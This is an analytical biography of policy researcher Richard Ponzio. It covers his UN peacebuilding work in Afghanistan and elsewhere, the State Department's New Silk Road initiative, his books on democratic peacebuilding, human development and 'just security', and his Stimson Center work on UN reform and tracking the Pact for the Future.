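# Richard Ponzio: a career from UN peacebuilding to the global governance of AI

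## Who is Richard Ponzio, and what did he do at the United Nations and the State Department?

Richard Ponzio is an American policy researcher who works on reforming the United Nations and other international institutions. He is a Senior Fellow at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, D.C., where he directs the Global Governance, Justice & Security Program. Earlier he spent about a decade with the UN, much of it in countries that were at war or had just emerged from war. He then joined the US State Department, where he coordinated a plan to stabilize Afghanistan through trade. Since 2023 he has co-written proposals for governing artificial intelligence through the UN.

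The Stimson Center's staff list had him under his present title in April 2026, and the *Future of International Cooperation Report 2026*, by Ponzio, Snyder and Durch, published that September, lists him as Program Director. The Global Institute's profile, *Dr. Richard Ponzio*, gives his program a different name, the Global and Regional Governance Innovation Program, but Stimson was still using the older name in the September report.

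Peacebuilding, the field Ponzio started in, is work to prevent violent conflict from starting or returning by strengthening institutions and addressing the causes of conflict. Peacekeepers may hold two armies apart, while peacebuilders train judges, organize elections or find work for former fighters so that there are fewer reasons to fight once the soldiers leave. Much of this work happens in fragile states, whose governments cannot reliably provide security, law and basic services. Global governance, the wider subject he moved to later, means the institutions, rules and practices through which states and others handle cross-border problems without a world government. Examples include the UN Security Council and climate treaties. The two subjects often overlap, since a war in a fragile state usually draws money, weapons and fighters from neighboring countries.

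### Education and the Islamabad fellowship

Ponzio has a bachelor's degree from Columbia University and master's degrees from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where he was a MacJannet Fellow, and the Fletcher School of Law & Diplomacy at Tufts University. His doctorate, in politics and international relations, is from Oxford, where he held a Clarendon Scholarship. His employers' biographies don't list years for these degrees, but the doctorate must have overlapped with his UN career, because he joined the UN in 1999 and Oxford's first Clarendon scholars arrived in 2001.

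According to the Stimson Center, he held a Fulbright fellowship at the Mahbub ul Haq Human Development Centre in Islamabad from 1997 to 1999. He studied how governance, security and development affect one another in South Asia. Haq was the Pakistani economist who launched the Human Development Report in 1990 at the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency. The report was meant to measure a country's progress by whether its people live long, go to school and have real choices, as well as by income. UNDP has published global reports since then, and many countries and regions produce their own.

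Ponzio kept a list of these reports that he worked on, which helps trace his early career. The SourceWatch wiki entry *Richard Ponzio* reproduces the list from a profile of his that was online in 2007. The earliest reports listed are the South Asian ones of 1998 and 1999, which date from the fellowship. Haq also remained a subject of his work. Stimson's list of Ponzio's publications includes an intellectual biography of the economist, which Oxford University Press published in 2008.

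### Ten years at the UN

According to his Stimson biography, Ponzio worked for the United Nations from 1999 to 2009, in senior policy and strategic planning positions in Afghanistan, Kosovo, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, the Solomon Islands and New York. The biography does not identify the UN bodies that employed him. *Dr. Richard Ponzio*, a profile from UNA-NCA, the Washington-area chapter of the United Nations Association, lists three: UNDP, the Department of Peacekeeping Operations (which ran the UN's peacekeeping missions) and the Peacebuilding Support Office at headquarters. The profile does not match them to places.

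Ponzio's UN work is best documented in Afghanistan. On August 1, 2005, UNDP's Afghanistan office introduced him in its newsletter, which SourceWatch quotes, as a Strategic Planning Advisor who had recently arrived from Oxford. He was to help the office strengthen its existing programs, plan its work for 2006 to 2008 and train its staff in policy analysis and advocacy. In the near term he would concentrate on the Afghanistan National Development Strategy, the government's plan for rebuilding the country. Sources record when he started but not when he left, although he also lists a contribution to Afghanistan's Human Development Report of 2006.

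The evidence is thinner for the Solomon Islands and Kosovo. Ponzio lists contributions to the Solomon Islands report of 2002, the Kosovo report of 2004, and the global reports of 2001 and 2002. All of these belong to UNDP's series, so UNDP was probably his employer in both places, though outside consultants also write for such reports. The published credits for the *Solomon Islands Human Development Report 2002*, by Kudu, Erekali and colleagues, list only a project director, five co-authors and an adviser, none of them Ponzio. He may still have played a smaller part, since long reports often have uncredited contributors, but the claim rests on his word.

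Pakistan and Sierra Leone appear only in a list, with no agency, title or year. It is also unclear where he worked for the peacekeeping department. The UN had large missions in Kosovo and Sierra Leone in those years, and he could have worked for either, or at headquarters.

Ponzio's time at the Peacebuilding Support Office is easier to date, because the office did not exist until the UN created the Peacebuilding Commission at the end of 2005. The Commission is a body of member states that tries to maintain attention and funding for countries after a war, when donors tend to lose interest, and the Support Office is its staff. Ponzio must have worked there between 2006 and 2009. He was writing about the Commission by May 2007, when his article on its origins and first practice appeared in UNIDIR's *The Peacebuilding Commission* (2007), a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute.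 Carolyn McAskie, who then headed the Support Office, wrote the opening comment for the same issue.

A month earlier, the journal *Global Governance* had published Ponzio's *Transforming Political Authority* (2007), a study of how the UN led efforts to build national and local democratic institutions in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2005. He had joined UNDP's Kabul office in 2005, which gave him a close view of the work and some stake in how it looked. Afghanistan later became the main case in his book *Democratic Peacebuilding* (2011).

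Several biographies list Bosnia among Ponzio's postings, though Stimson's does not. The Portobello Bookshop's *Richard Ponzio*, an author note from his years at The Hague Institute for Global Justice, includes it among the places where he served with the UN. So does ACUNS's *Richard Ponzio*, a March 2021 profile from the Academic Council on the United Nations System, an association of scholars and practitioners. The Doha Forum's *Dr. Richard Ponzio* combines his UN and State Department postings in one list, so Bosnia could belong to either. None of the three gives a year, agency or job title for Bosnia. He was probably there with the UN, since two biographies place him there with the UN and none places him there with the State Department alone. Stimson's list covers senior positions from 1999 on, so the Bosnian job may have been junior or earlier, but this is a guess.

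### Two posts at the State Department

Ponzio then moved to the US State Department, where Stimson lists two posts, in order but without dates. In the first, he was a Senior Strategy and Policy Officer in the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which works on preventing and containing conflicts abroad. There he started a global network of peacebuilding and stabilization organizations, some run by a single government and others by many governments together. Such a network makes sense because these organizations often work in the same few countries without knowing one another's plans. But Stimson doesn't name the network or its members, so it is hard to judge how much it achieved.

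He then joined the Office of the Special Representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, which the Obama administration had set up in 2009 to handle the two countries as one problem. As a Senior Adviser, he worked on the New Silk Road initiative, first for Hillary Clinton and then for John Kerry, who succeeded her in February 2013. By 2014 Ponzio was in The Hague, directing the Albright-Gambari Commission on global security and justice.

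It is less certain how much of the New Silk Road was his own idea. The Stimson and ACUNS biographies say he "conceptualized and coordinated" it, but UNA-NCA says only that he coordinated it. The dates make the more modest version more likely. Clinton launched the initiative in a speech in Chennai in July 2011, and the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations opened that November. If he worked in the bureau before joining the Afghanistan office, the plan already had a name and a public outline when he arrived. However, the biographies may be using the bureau's name for the smaller office it replaced, in which case he could have arrived sooner. He may well have worked out much of what the slogan meant in practice, but he was not its sole inventor. American scholars of Central Asia had been promoting similar plans for years.

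### The New Silk Road

The plan relied on Afghanistan's position between Central Asia, which has energy to sell, and South Asia, which is short of it. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, said in an editorial that Pakistan had 30 percent less electricity than it needed, while Tajikistan could export surplus power in summer. It added that India had only half the natural gas it needed, while Turkmenistan had the second-largest gas field in the world. A network of trade and transit routes would run from India to Kazakhstan and beyond, with Afghanistan at its center.

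A pipeline crossing Afghanistan from north to south shows how the initiative could promote peace. The Afghan government would collect transit fees, which it could spend on salaries and services that foreign donors would otherwise have to fund. Some of the energy would stay in the country. The seller and the buyer would both lose money if fighting closed the route, so both would have a reason to want Afghanistan peaceful. The timing also mattered because NATO planned to end its combat mission at the end of 2014, and aid was widely expected to shrink afterwards. *The NSRI and the BRI* (2020), a working paper that compares the American initiative with China's Belt and Road, traces this reasoning to theories of regional integration, in which peace develops more through shared work and trade than through treaties.

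The two main projects were for energy. The TAPI pipeline was to bring gas from Turkmenistan through Afghanistan to Pakistan and India. CASA-1000 was a power line that would carry hydroelectricity in summer from Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to Afghanistan and Pakistan. The plan also included railways, roads and simpler customs procedures.

Even VOA conceded that many people had doubted the plan at first, because few regions trade so little with their neighbors. George Gavrilis, a specialist on the region, raised a more basic objection in *Why Regional Solutions Won't Help Afghanistan*, published in October 2011, when Washington, the UN and NATO were all calling for regional answers ahead of a conference in Istanbul. He argued that the neighbors were either uninterested in helping or working to undermine the government in Kabul. If he was right, the mechanism would fail at an early step. A pipeline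 gives a neighbor a reason to want peace only if its gains from trade outweigh whatever it gets from a weak or divided Afghanistan, which was doubtful for Pakistan in particular.

The record is mixed, with more progress on rail than on energy. Fair Observer, a news and opinion site, cited a railway between Turkmenistan and Afghanistan and a freight train that had come from China to Hairatan, a town on Afghanistan's border with Uzbekistan. Both were gains, though Turkmenistan and China had their own reasons for them and might have gone ahead without an American initiative. The big energy projects stalled. An article in Small Wars Journal describes trouble starting TAPI and a permanent deadlock over CASA-1000. Its clearest example is the Rogun Dam in Tajikistan, a Soviet plan some four decades old that could have sent spare power to Afghanistan. Uzbekistan, which lies downstream and needs the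 water for its cotton, opposed the dam, and the rivalry between the two governments held it up for years. These delays came from disagreements among the sellers, which had little to do with the Taliban and which peace in Afghanistan would not have resolved.

Ponzio kept defending the regional approach after he left government. In December 2014 he wrote in *Foreign Policy* about the aftermath of the London Conference on Afghanistan, which the British prime minister and the new Afghan president, Ashraf Ghani, had hosted that month. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Five Key Priorities for the London Conference on Afghanistan* (2014) explained that the meeting was a chance to secure continued foreign support for the country. A year later Ponzio published "Stability in Afghanistan Is Regional, Stupid" in the same magazine.

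The fullest statement came between the two, in *Building Peace in Afghanistan through Regional Economic Integration*, a November 2015 working paper from The Hague Institute for Global Justice. In his summary of the paper, Ponzio writes that Afghanistan and its partners can either keep relying on foreign aid and military help that will not last, or turn the country into a trade and transit hub that supports itself. He thinks the second is the obvious choice because the country's economic, political and security problems are regional. He is more cautious about results, saying that closer economic ties with Afghanistan's neighbors "might be the best chance for a political breakthrough".

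Much of the paper is about how to organize this. Two sets of meetings already existed, the Regional Economic Cooperation Conferences on Afghanistan (RECCA), which began in Kabul in 2005, and the Istanbul Process, also known as the Heart of Asia, which began in 2011. According to Salam Watandar's *Coordination and Preparation Process initiated for RECCA VI*, Afghanistan's foreign ministry considered them complementary, with RECCA for economic cooperation and the Istanbul Process for politics and security. But their roles overlapped after the Istanbul Process took on trade and infrastructure in 2012, through what it called confidence-building measures. Ponzio reviewed what each forum did well and how closely the two worked together, and recommended ways to coordinate them better and get more of their decisions carried out.

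This is sensible advice for a diplomat, and it shows his habit of looking for faults in how institutions fit together. It does less to answer Gavrilis. Better coordination helps governments that share a goal but get in each other's way, though it does little about a neighbor that prefers Kabul weak or upstream and downstream rivals who disagree over a river. The choice he offered was also too simple, because both options could fail at once if aid ran out before the trade arrived.

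He adjusted the argument in *Central Asia's Growing Role in Building Peace and Regional Connectivity with Afghanistan*, a report for the US Institute of Peace. In it, Hamidzada and Ponzio (2019) objected to Washington's focus on Pakistan. They accepted that Pakistan was crucial to any peace, but thought the case for working with the five Central Asian republics to the north was similarly persuasive. This fit the evidence better, since the existing rail links ran north. TAPI had also progressed a little by then, and the report includes a photograph of workers at a ceremony for the start of construction on one section.

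Two years later the Afghan government collapsed. Frederick Starr, one of the scholars who had long argued for trade routes through Afghanistan, wrote for the Silk Road Studies Program after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that the American withdrawal risked indefinitely postponing Central Asia's direct links to the sea. Ponzio wrote in an October 2021 commentary on Project Syndicate's *Richard Ponzio* page that working with the Taliban might be the best way to avoid more violence, and called it "the least bad option". The Taliban now also argue for trade through Afghanistan. At the Termez Dialogue, a meeting on links between Central and South Asia, their commerce minister, Nooruddin Azizi, described the country as an indispensable bridge between the two regions and said it was ready to work with its neighbors on trade and transit, The Times of Central Asia reported.

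## What do his main books argue?

The earliest of Ponzio's three main books is about how outsiders might help build a capable government after a war. The New Silk Road needed such a government in Kabul to collect transit fees and keep the roads open. The next two books, which he wrote or edited with others, are about international institutions rather than single countries. One traces the idea of human development through the UN and other global bodies. The other proposes judging reforms by whether they deliver both security and justice.

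### Democratic Peacebuilding

After the Cold War, the UN and its partners tried to build democratic institutions in places from the western Balkans to the South Pacific. In *Democratic Peacebuilding*, Ponzio (2011) asks what limited their progress.

His answer starts with political authority, which is power that people accept as rightful. A police officer and a militia commander can both stop a car, but the driver may think only one of them has the right to. In Afghanistan, religious leaders, tribal elders, militia commanders and technocrats (trained officials in the new ministries) all claimed authority on different grounds. Foreign officials tended to look for legitimacy in elections and written law, and Ponzio thinks peacebuilders overlooked how this differed from the local claims. A donor can pay for a courthouse, but it will change little if people still trust the elders to settle their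 disputes.

Most of his evidence comes from the Bonn Agreement, which Afghan factions opposed to the Taliban reached in Germany in December 2001. It set a timetable for an interim administration, a transitional government, a new constitution and elections. Afghans completed this process in 2005, and Ponzio follows it and the four years after it through interviews, focus groups and an opinion survey. Afghanistan is the only country named in the chapter titles that Ponzio gives. Another chapter traces international peacebuilding from the end of the Cold War to the founding of the Peacebuilding Commission. The other fragile states in the book's title therefore seem to provide background more than a test of the argument, and a single country can't show whether the argument holds elsewhere.

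Ponzio was more confident in his 2007 article on the same subject. He called the UN's approach risky because it pursued democracy with a "light footprint" (a small foreign presence) during an insurgency. But he judged that it had begun to work, and that rule by religious scholars, elders and warlords was giving way to a hybrid that included elected leaders. He credited international peacebuilders with helping to improve governance and reduce political violence. The summary of the 2011 book has nearly the same sentence, except that peacebuilders "can contribute" to these results. The change was sensible, because the insurgency had spread by then.

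In both, he advised outsiders to help a society reconcile its competing kinds of authority and deepen its democracy over time. He warned against the easier course of lowering the standard for success and leaving sooner.

The book had a favorable but modest reception. A. Paczynska, reviewing it for the library magazine CHOICE, called it "timely" and recommended it to advanced undergraduates and above. Most of the other published praise comes from endorsements, including one by Omar Zakhilwal, then Afghanistan's finance minister, who had an obvious interest in continued foreign support.

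A later study of Cambodia, East Timor and Afghanistan engages more with the method. Its chapter *International Intervention and Elite Incentives* lists Ponzio's book among the studies of individual countries, then criticizes the wider literature for treating intervention as something applied to a country from outside. It argues that the UN needs local partners to govern with, and that choosing them gives some politicians authority and money, which elections then help them keep. Ponzio's attention to local ideas of authority answers part of this criticism, but it deals less with the possibility that the foreigners were themselves deciding which authorities would win.

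### The critics and the Taliban's return

Other critics were already making a related complaint in 2007. Suhrke (2007), in *Democratization of a Dependent State*, noted that Afghanistan had had six constitutions between 1923 and 1990, most of which provided for national assemblies and elections in some form. The scale of foreign involvement was new, and she thought it devalued the institutions it was supposed to promote. Seminar's *‘Installing’ democracy in Afghanistan* objected on principle that democracy means the people concerned decide for themselves, so imposing it contradicts its purpose.

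Suhrke's "heavy foreign hand" and Ponzio's "light footprint" describe the same years, and both can be accurate because the UN kept its own presence small while foreign governments supplied most of the money and troops. But Afghan voters had little reason to distinguish the UN from those governments, so Suhrke's description is more useful for judging legitimacy.

Later fieldwork supports Ponzio's diagnosis better than his remedy. Florian Weigand drew on 498 interviews from 2014–15 and 2019 to study how Afghans saw the state, strongmen, the Taliban and local community leaders. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), he concluded that legitimacy depends less on procedures than on how those in power treat people in direct dealings, which he calls "interactive dignity". If so, Ponzio was right that foreigners misread authority, but an election would do little for the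 legitimacy of a government whose police demand bribes at checkpoints.

The Afghan republic fell when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Biden Was Right* took the collapse as evidence that two decades of steady support had failed to create institutions that could survive on their own. Brookings' *Biden was wrong on Afghanistan* argues instead that Washington could not avoid nation-building once it had overthrown the Taliban, because Afghans then needed a new government. It also notes that the Bush administration refused a peace deal with the Taliban in December 2001.

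The collapse is strong evidence against the optimism of 2007. It is weaker evidence against the general theory, since the republic also lost its main military backer, and Ponzio could reply that Afghans never reconciled their competing authorities. But the theory can be tested only if there is a way to tell whether reconciliation has happened before the outcome is known. Otherwise, any success could be credited to reconciliation and any failure blamed on its absence.

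The refused deal also points to a gap in the original plan. By Ponzio's own account, the UN was trying to unite the non-Taliban factions, so the reconciliation he admired left out the movement that eventually won. He came close to conceding this in an October 2021 commentary, which Project Syndicate published seven weeks after Kabul fell and The Daily Star ran as *The least bad option for Afghanistan*. In it he quotes Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN diplomat who played a central part at Bonn, calling the failure to speak to the Taliban in 2002 and 2003 one of his biggest mistakes.

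Ponzio wanted the UN to do more to mediate between Afghanistan's parties, bring the Taliban together with donors and neighboring powers, report on human rights, coordinate relief, and manage development aid through emergency trust funds. Nearly half the population, 18.5 million Afghans, needed humanitarian help. In return for recognition and aid, the Taliban would have to meet conditions such as making progress toward an inclusive government, acting against terrorist groups, and protecting civilians.

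CSIS's *Living with the Taliban?* reached a similar but less hopeful conclusion. It warned that any cooperation would mean accepting many of the Taliban's restrictions on human rights, though this might still be the best option left. Ponzio's version depended on the Taliban wanting recognition enough to make concessions for it, even though he thought the West had almost no political leverage over them. The political part of the bargain has gone badly. The Taliban kept power to themselves and barred girls from secondary school, yet Russia recognized their government in July 2025.

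### Human Development and Global Institutions

Human development, the idea behind UNDP's reports, treats income as one means of widening people's choices. By this standard, people assessing a dam should ask who gets clean water and who loses land, as well as how much electricity the dam will sell.

Mahbub ul Haq, whose Islamabad center had given Ponzio his first research post, worked with the economist Amartya Sen and others to turn the idea into something governments could compare. Their Human Development Index combines health, education and income into a single number. Haq wanted one number because gross national product was also one, and a more complicated measure would have had little chance of competing with it.

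UNDP converts each part of the index to a score between 0 and 1. For health, it subtracts 20 years from a country's life expectancy and divides by 65, so a life expectancy of 65 scores about 0.69. It uses the logarithm of income because an extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Since 2010 the index has been the cube root of the product of the three scores. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would average 0.70, but its index is only 0.62, so high scores in two areas can't fully make up for a low score in the third. The index leaves out political freedom.

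Ponzio wrote *Human Development and Global Institutions* (2016) with Arunabha Ghosh, the founding head of a research institute on energy, environment and water in New Delhi. They ask how the idea of human development changed international bodies after the Cold War. They argue that it profoundly affected what these bodies put on their agendas and which programs they funded, and that it helped keep the big multilateral development agencies relevant. They support this with policy histories. The book starts with the idea's influence in the 1990s and the strengths and weaknesses of its measures. It then covers trade, water, energy and the environment, followed by democratic governance, human rights and peacebuilding.

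Haq's interest in global institutions was part of the project early on. The IMF's *The Economists Who Shaped Development* (2025), a review of a history by David Engerman, describes how Haq, Sen and the Bangladeshi economist Rehman Sobhan shifted their attention from inequality within countries to inequality between them. This led them to connect redistribution with reform of international finance.

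It is harder to show how much the idea of human development changed what agencies did. They had other reasons to rethink their work in the 1990s, including the end of Cold War aid rivalries and anger at the spending cuts that lenders had demanded from poor countries. An agency can also adopt the language of human development without spending its money differently. Ponzio, at least, also wrote as someone sympathetic to the idea, since he had contributed to Human Development Reports and co-edited the 2008 biography of Haq.

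They did not treat the idea's success as secure. According to the Stimson Center's account of the book's Washington launch in September 2017, the question was whether the UN, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization could keep their members' support. Ponzio and Ghosh wanted new thinking about migration, violent extremism, scarce resources and the shift to cleaner energy. The friendly panel included Haq's widow, Khadija Haq, and an official from UNDP's Human Development Report Office.

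### Just Security in an Undergoverned World

Haq had also applied human development to security. The 1994 Human Development Report popularized "human security", which covers threats to people's lives, such as hunger, disease and repression, as well as threats to borders. Ponzio takes up a similar concern in his third main book, which centers on justice.

*Just Security in an Undergoverned World* (Durch, Larik and Ponzio, 2018) collects 19 chapters as a companion to the report of the Albright-Gambari Commission. According to the Stimson Center, the book starts from the paradox that the institutions founded after World War II have grown in reach while losing the political support of their richest and most powerful members. The three editors wrote the introduction, the conceptual chapter and the conclusion together, and Ponzio wrote a chapter with Tom Buitelaar on building coalitions for reform.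 Other specialists wrote most of the rest.

The editors' remedy is "just security". *Just Security and Global Governance* (Durch, Larik and Ponzio, 2025) defines it as the claim that a solution to a global problem can last only if it addresses both security and justice, "without privileging one over the other". Their fullest explanation of why is in the article *Just Security and the Crisis of Global Governance* (Durch, Larik and Ponzio, 2016). They argue that security helps justice because courts and rights need stable conditions to take root. Justice helps security by removing causes of conflict such as corruption and inequality, and by making governments look beyond the immediate emergency. One of their examples is the UN Security Council. The more unrepresentative it looks, the less legitimacy it has, and the weaker the whole system of collective security becomes.

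Edward Newman and Eamon Aloyo wrote the book's chapter on conflict prevention. They had covered the evidence in a background paper for the commission, *Preventing the Kinds of Conflicts that are Hardest to Resolve*. They write that since World War II, civil conflicts have been about five times as common as wars between states and have killed about five times as many people. By one estimate, around 90 percent of the civil conflicts of the 2000s were in societies that had recently experienced widespread violence.

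A weak state often keeps order through repression and favors to its supporters. This may quiet a province for a while, but those left out develop grievances, and the state is too weak to manage the conflict when it comes. More soldiers would not resolve those grievances, so Newman and Aloyo want governments and the UN to work earlier on deprivation, inequality and access to politics. They think the world neglects this kind of prevention. They also note that weak states and violence go together, but that it isn't always clear which causes which.

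Their paper also raises a problem for the editors: weak states are especially prone to violence when they liberalize, so more justice can mean less security, at least for a time. This is the most serious objection to just security, because policymakers need guidance most when the two goals conflict. For example, a mediator may have to offer a warlord amnesty to end a war, and knowing that peace and justice support each other in the long run doesn't settle whether to offer it.

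In the 2016 article, the editors accept that sanctions and military action can harm civilians, and that foreign missions sometimes protect their own troops before they build courts. They reply that any priority given to security should be short, and that human rights law, the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement should limit it throughout. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that forbids putting either goal first, and the editors give no test for when the exception should end. Ponzio's own advice on the Taliban shows the difficulty, because he was prepared to work with a government that had taken power by force in the hope that better treatment of Afghans would follow.

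The idea is more useful for designing rules before a crisis. The 2016 article discusses solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. One country might see this as cheap protection from warming, while another lost its rain. The editors would treat such research as an experiment on human subjects. An expert board would have to approve each test, and UN members would agree to treat its decisions as binding. Any test meant to affect other countries would also need their formal consent. The editors' concern for justice determines who gets a say in these decisions, and their concern for security is the reason to consult those countries early.

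In the book itself, Stoett reaches a similar answer for environmental crime in *Unearthing Under-Governed Territory*. He finds existing international law inadequate on its own and raises the idea of a new international court to deter ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. Both proposals need powerful states to accept limits on themselves, but the book's premise is that those states were already withdrawing their support.

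Most of the published praise for the book comes from endorsements, including one by Ghosh, Ponzio's co-author on the previous book. Chenoy (2019) also wrote a three-page review of it in the journal *Global Change, Peace and Security*. In a 2025 article, the book's editors (Durch and colleagues) acknowledged that the turn against multilateral cooperation they had noticed in 2019 was not temporary, though they still thought its effects made reform more urgent.

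## What has he built at The Hague Institute and the Stimson Center?

*Just Security in an Undergoverned World* grew out of a commission that Ponzio helped run from the Netherlands. After leaving the State Department, he joined The Hague Institute for Global Justice, a think tank, and became head of its Global Governance Program. The Stimson Center's *Invitation to the Commission on Global Security, Justice & Governance* (2015), a notice for a June event, lists him under that title.

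According to The Hague Institute for Global Justice's *Global Governance*, the program looked for gaps in how countries manage shared problems. It focused particularly on negotiations to create or reform international bodies. Its subjects included UN reform, migration, and the transfer of climate-friendly technology to developing countries.

### The Albright-Gambari Commission

The institute and the Stimson Center convened the commission in 2014. Madeleine Albright, the former US secretary of state, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister who had also headed the UN's political department, co-chaired it. Ponzio was project director, according to the author note on an article by Joris Larik and Ponzio. William Durch of Stimson was research director and Larik was on the core team, so all three editors of the 2018 book came from the commission's staff.

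The commission's chairs presented *Confronting the Crisis of Global Governance* at the Peace Palace in The Hague on June 16, 2015, after more than twenty consultations in different countries, according to the Stimson Center's *16 June at the Peace Palace* (2015). The commission covered violence in fragile states, climate change, and the economic shocks and cyberattacks that spread through a closely connected world economy. For each, it asked which institution was failing and how governments could repair or replace it.

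Three of the commission's proposals concerned UN bodies. It wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to use their vetoes with more restraint, and the UN Peacebuilding Commission to become a stronger council. It also wanted more states to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which can rule on a dispute only if the governments involved have consented. It thought UN bodies should also be more inventive in how they use their power to ask the Court for advisory opinions.

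By contrast, permanent members now use the veto more often, casting an average of 1.4 vetoes a year from 1990 to 2015 and 5.2 a year from 2016 to 2025, according to Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues (2026) in *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, under a procedure that Liechtenstein proposed. The debates make a veto more embarrassing, but Ponzio and colleagues see no sign yet that they have changed the Council's behavior. Ponzio and colleagues want the Assembly to follow its debates with resolutions.

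The word "crisis" in the report's title may have seemed alarmist in 2015. Larik, Durch and Ponzio (2020) thought events since then, including Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, had made it more apt. The same events made the commission's proposals harder to carry out.

### From a commission to a network

Ponzio then moved to Stimson to direct Just Security 2020, a program to promote the commission's recommendations. The Stimson Center's *Strengthening Global Governance* dates the program from 2016 to 2020, the year of the UN's 75th anniversary. He and his colleagues worked toward the anniversary, publishing an "innovation agenda" for it in 2019 and a list of ten reforms in 2020.

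Ponzio co-directs the Global Governance Innovation Network (GGIN), through which his current program at Stimson does much of its work. Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Network* describes the network's purpose as bringing together scholars and policymakers, including younger researchers from rich and developing countries. The network publishes policy briefs and a podcast and holds discussions with diplomats. In 2023 it released a survey of attitudes to global governance in twelve large countries.

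That project page lists four partners, which are Stimson, the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS), the Brazilian think tank Plataforma CIPÓ and Leiden University. By June 2026 there were seven, after the Savannah Centre for Diplomacy, Democracy and Development in Nigeria, the Global Institute for Strategic Research, and the Council on Energy, Environment and Water in New Delhi joined. Several partners have ties to people Ponzio already knew. Larik teaches at Leiden, Gambari founded the Savannah Centre, and Ghosh, his co-author on human development, was the founding head of the New Delhi council. The network has a wider geographical reach than a Washington think tank would have alone, but its members' opinions probably vary less than the list of countries suggests.

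The team publishes two annual reports. The *Global Governance Innovation Report* has come out each June since 2023 and has covered peace and humanitarian action, economic institutions, the environment, and then peace and security again. The *Future of International Cooperation Report* comes out each September and is published jointly with the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar. Stimson and the forum have published a joint report every year since 2019, and it has had its current name since 2023.

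Ponzio also co-directs T20 U.S., the think-tank forum that accompanies the 2026 American presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The forum launched its working groups in Washington in April, after running an online consultation with GGIN. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December. The timing is awkward for such work because the US government withdrew from 66 international organizations in January, 31 of them part of the UN.

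### The Peacebuilding Council

The proposal for a Peacebuilding Council is a good test of how much influence such ideas have, because Ponzio knew the existing Peacebuilding Commission from his time in its support office. The commission can offer advice, but it can't make UN agencies follow a common plan. Ponzio and colleagues write that its effectiveness has always depended on whether governments, especially those on the Security Council, act on its recommendations.

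In its press release on the 2015 report, the Stimson Center said the new council would have authority to coordinate, more money and expertise, and a new focus on prevention, including "peacebuilding audits". The model was the Human Rights Council, which replaced a weaker commission after a UN summit in 2005 and now reviews the record of every member state.

Suppose a country is two years from an election and its militias are rearming. Today the Peacebuilding Commission could discuss the situation if the government was willing, then send advice to the Security Council. A Peacebuilding Council could start with an audit of the risks, then press UN agencies to focus on the same few problems, such as a police force that only one ethnic group trusts. It could also help find the money before fighting started.

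In March 2024 Ponzio, Sultan Barakat and Mubarak Al-Kuwari wrote that there was reason to hope for real progress on peacebuilding that year. They were writing ahead of the Pact for the Future, which governments adopted that September at the UN's Summit of the Future. The pact contains 56 broad commitments, called "actions", which break down into 363 more specific ones.

In Action 44 of the Pact, governments promised to strengthen the Peacebuilding Commission. They agreed to use it more to share experience and raise money, and encouraged it to consult civil society and business. But the commission kept its name and advisory role, and governments tied their promises to its existing mandate and to efforts that the countries concerned own and lead.

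A 2025 review of the UN's peacebuilding work went a little further. In matching resolutions, the General Assembly and the Security Council brought the UN's country teams and the international lenders into the commission's discussions of individual countries. They also created an annual Peacebuilding Week and asked for better evidence of results. These changes provide some of the coordination and expertise that the 2015 proposal sought, but not the authority it wanted.

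Money is a separate problem. The UN's Peacebuilding Fund, which pays for projects on the ground, received $132.3 million in voluntary contributions in 2025, about half of its $250 million target. The General Assembly agreed to give it a more dependable $50 million a year from members' compulsory dues, starting in January 2025. That decision was not a result of the Pact, which the Assembly adopted in the following session.

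Ponzio and colleagues expect three main sources of resistance to reforming the UN's peace and security work: permanent members of the Security Council, developing countries worried about their sovereignty, and donors short of money. All three could resist a Peacebuilding Council. The General Assembly and the Security Council jointly founded the present commission, so replacing it would probably need the consent of both, which would give each permanent member a veto. A government facing an audit might fear that a poor result would frighten investors or give its rivals an excuse to interfere. Donors find it hard to justify spending on prevention to their voters because nobody can prove that it prevented a war.

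The objection about sovereignty has some merit. An audit could have real consequences for a small state that depends on aid, while a permanent member could ignore its own. Auditing every country would make the process look fairer but would not remove this difference in power. And if the commission is weak because governments won't act on its advice, raising its rank may not help much, since the same governments would sit on the new council and pay for it.

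By 2026, Ponzio and his colleagues had chosen ten actions that could become the Pact's best-remembered achievements by 2028, partly because they already had momentum. Action 44 was not among them. For peacebuilding, they proposed a Civilian Protection Support Mechanism, with 2,400 additional staff who could keep protecting people after peacekeepers leave. They also want peacekeepers to return to the narrower job of observing and deterring, because "stabilization" missions in countries such as Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo required more than the UN could deliver.

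The new plan is in tension with Ponzio's earlier books. In 2011 he warned against lowering the standard for success and leaving sooner, and the plan lowers the standard for soldiers. But it would give some of the harder work to civilians, who are cheaper and whom a host government may accept more readily.

### Keeping score on the Pact

Ponzio's team and the New School, a university in New York, built a system for checking whether governments keep the Pact's promises. The Pact has no single system of its own for doing this before its official review in September 2028. The team's system covered 24 of the 56 actions in 2025 and 40 in 2026, and they plan to cover all of them in 2027.

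The method comes from the evaluation of aid projects. For each commitment, the researchers choose something measurable and set a target. They record where it stood in September 2024, when governments adopted the Pact, and compare this with the latest figures. They then give it one of four ratings. The 2026 edition rated 452 indicators:

| Rating | Rule | Indicators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive progress | Moved at least 5% toward the target | 132 | 29% |
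| Minimal progress | Moved toward it by less than 5% | 120 | 27% |
| No progress | No significant change | 136 | 30% |
| Regression | Moved back by at least 5% | 64 | 14% |

Peace and security did worst, with 20 percent of its indicators going backward, followed by global governance with 17 percent. In science and technology, almost 7 percent went backward. This pattern is plausible and useful to a diplomat deciding where to put effort.

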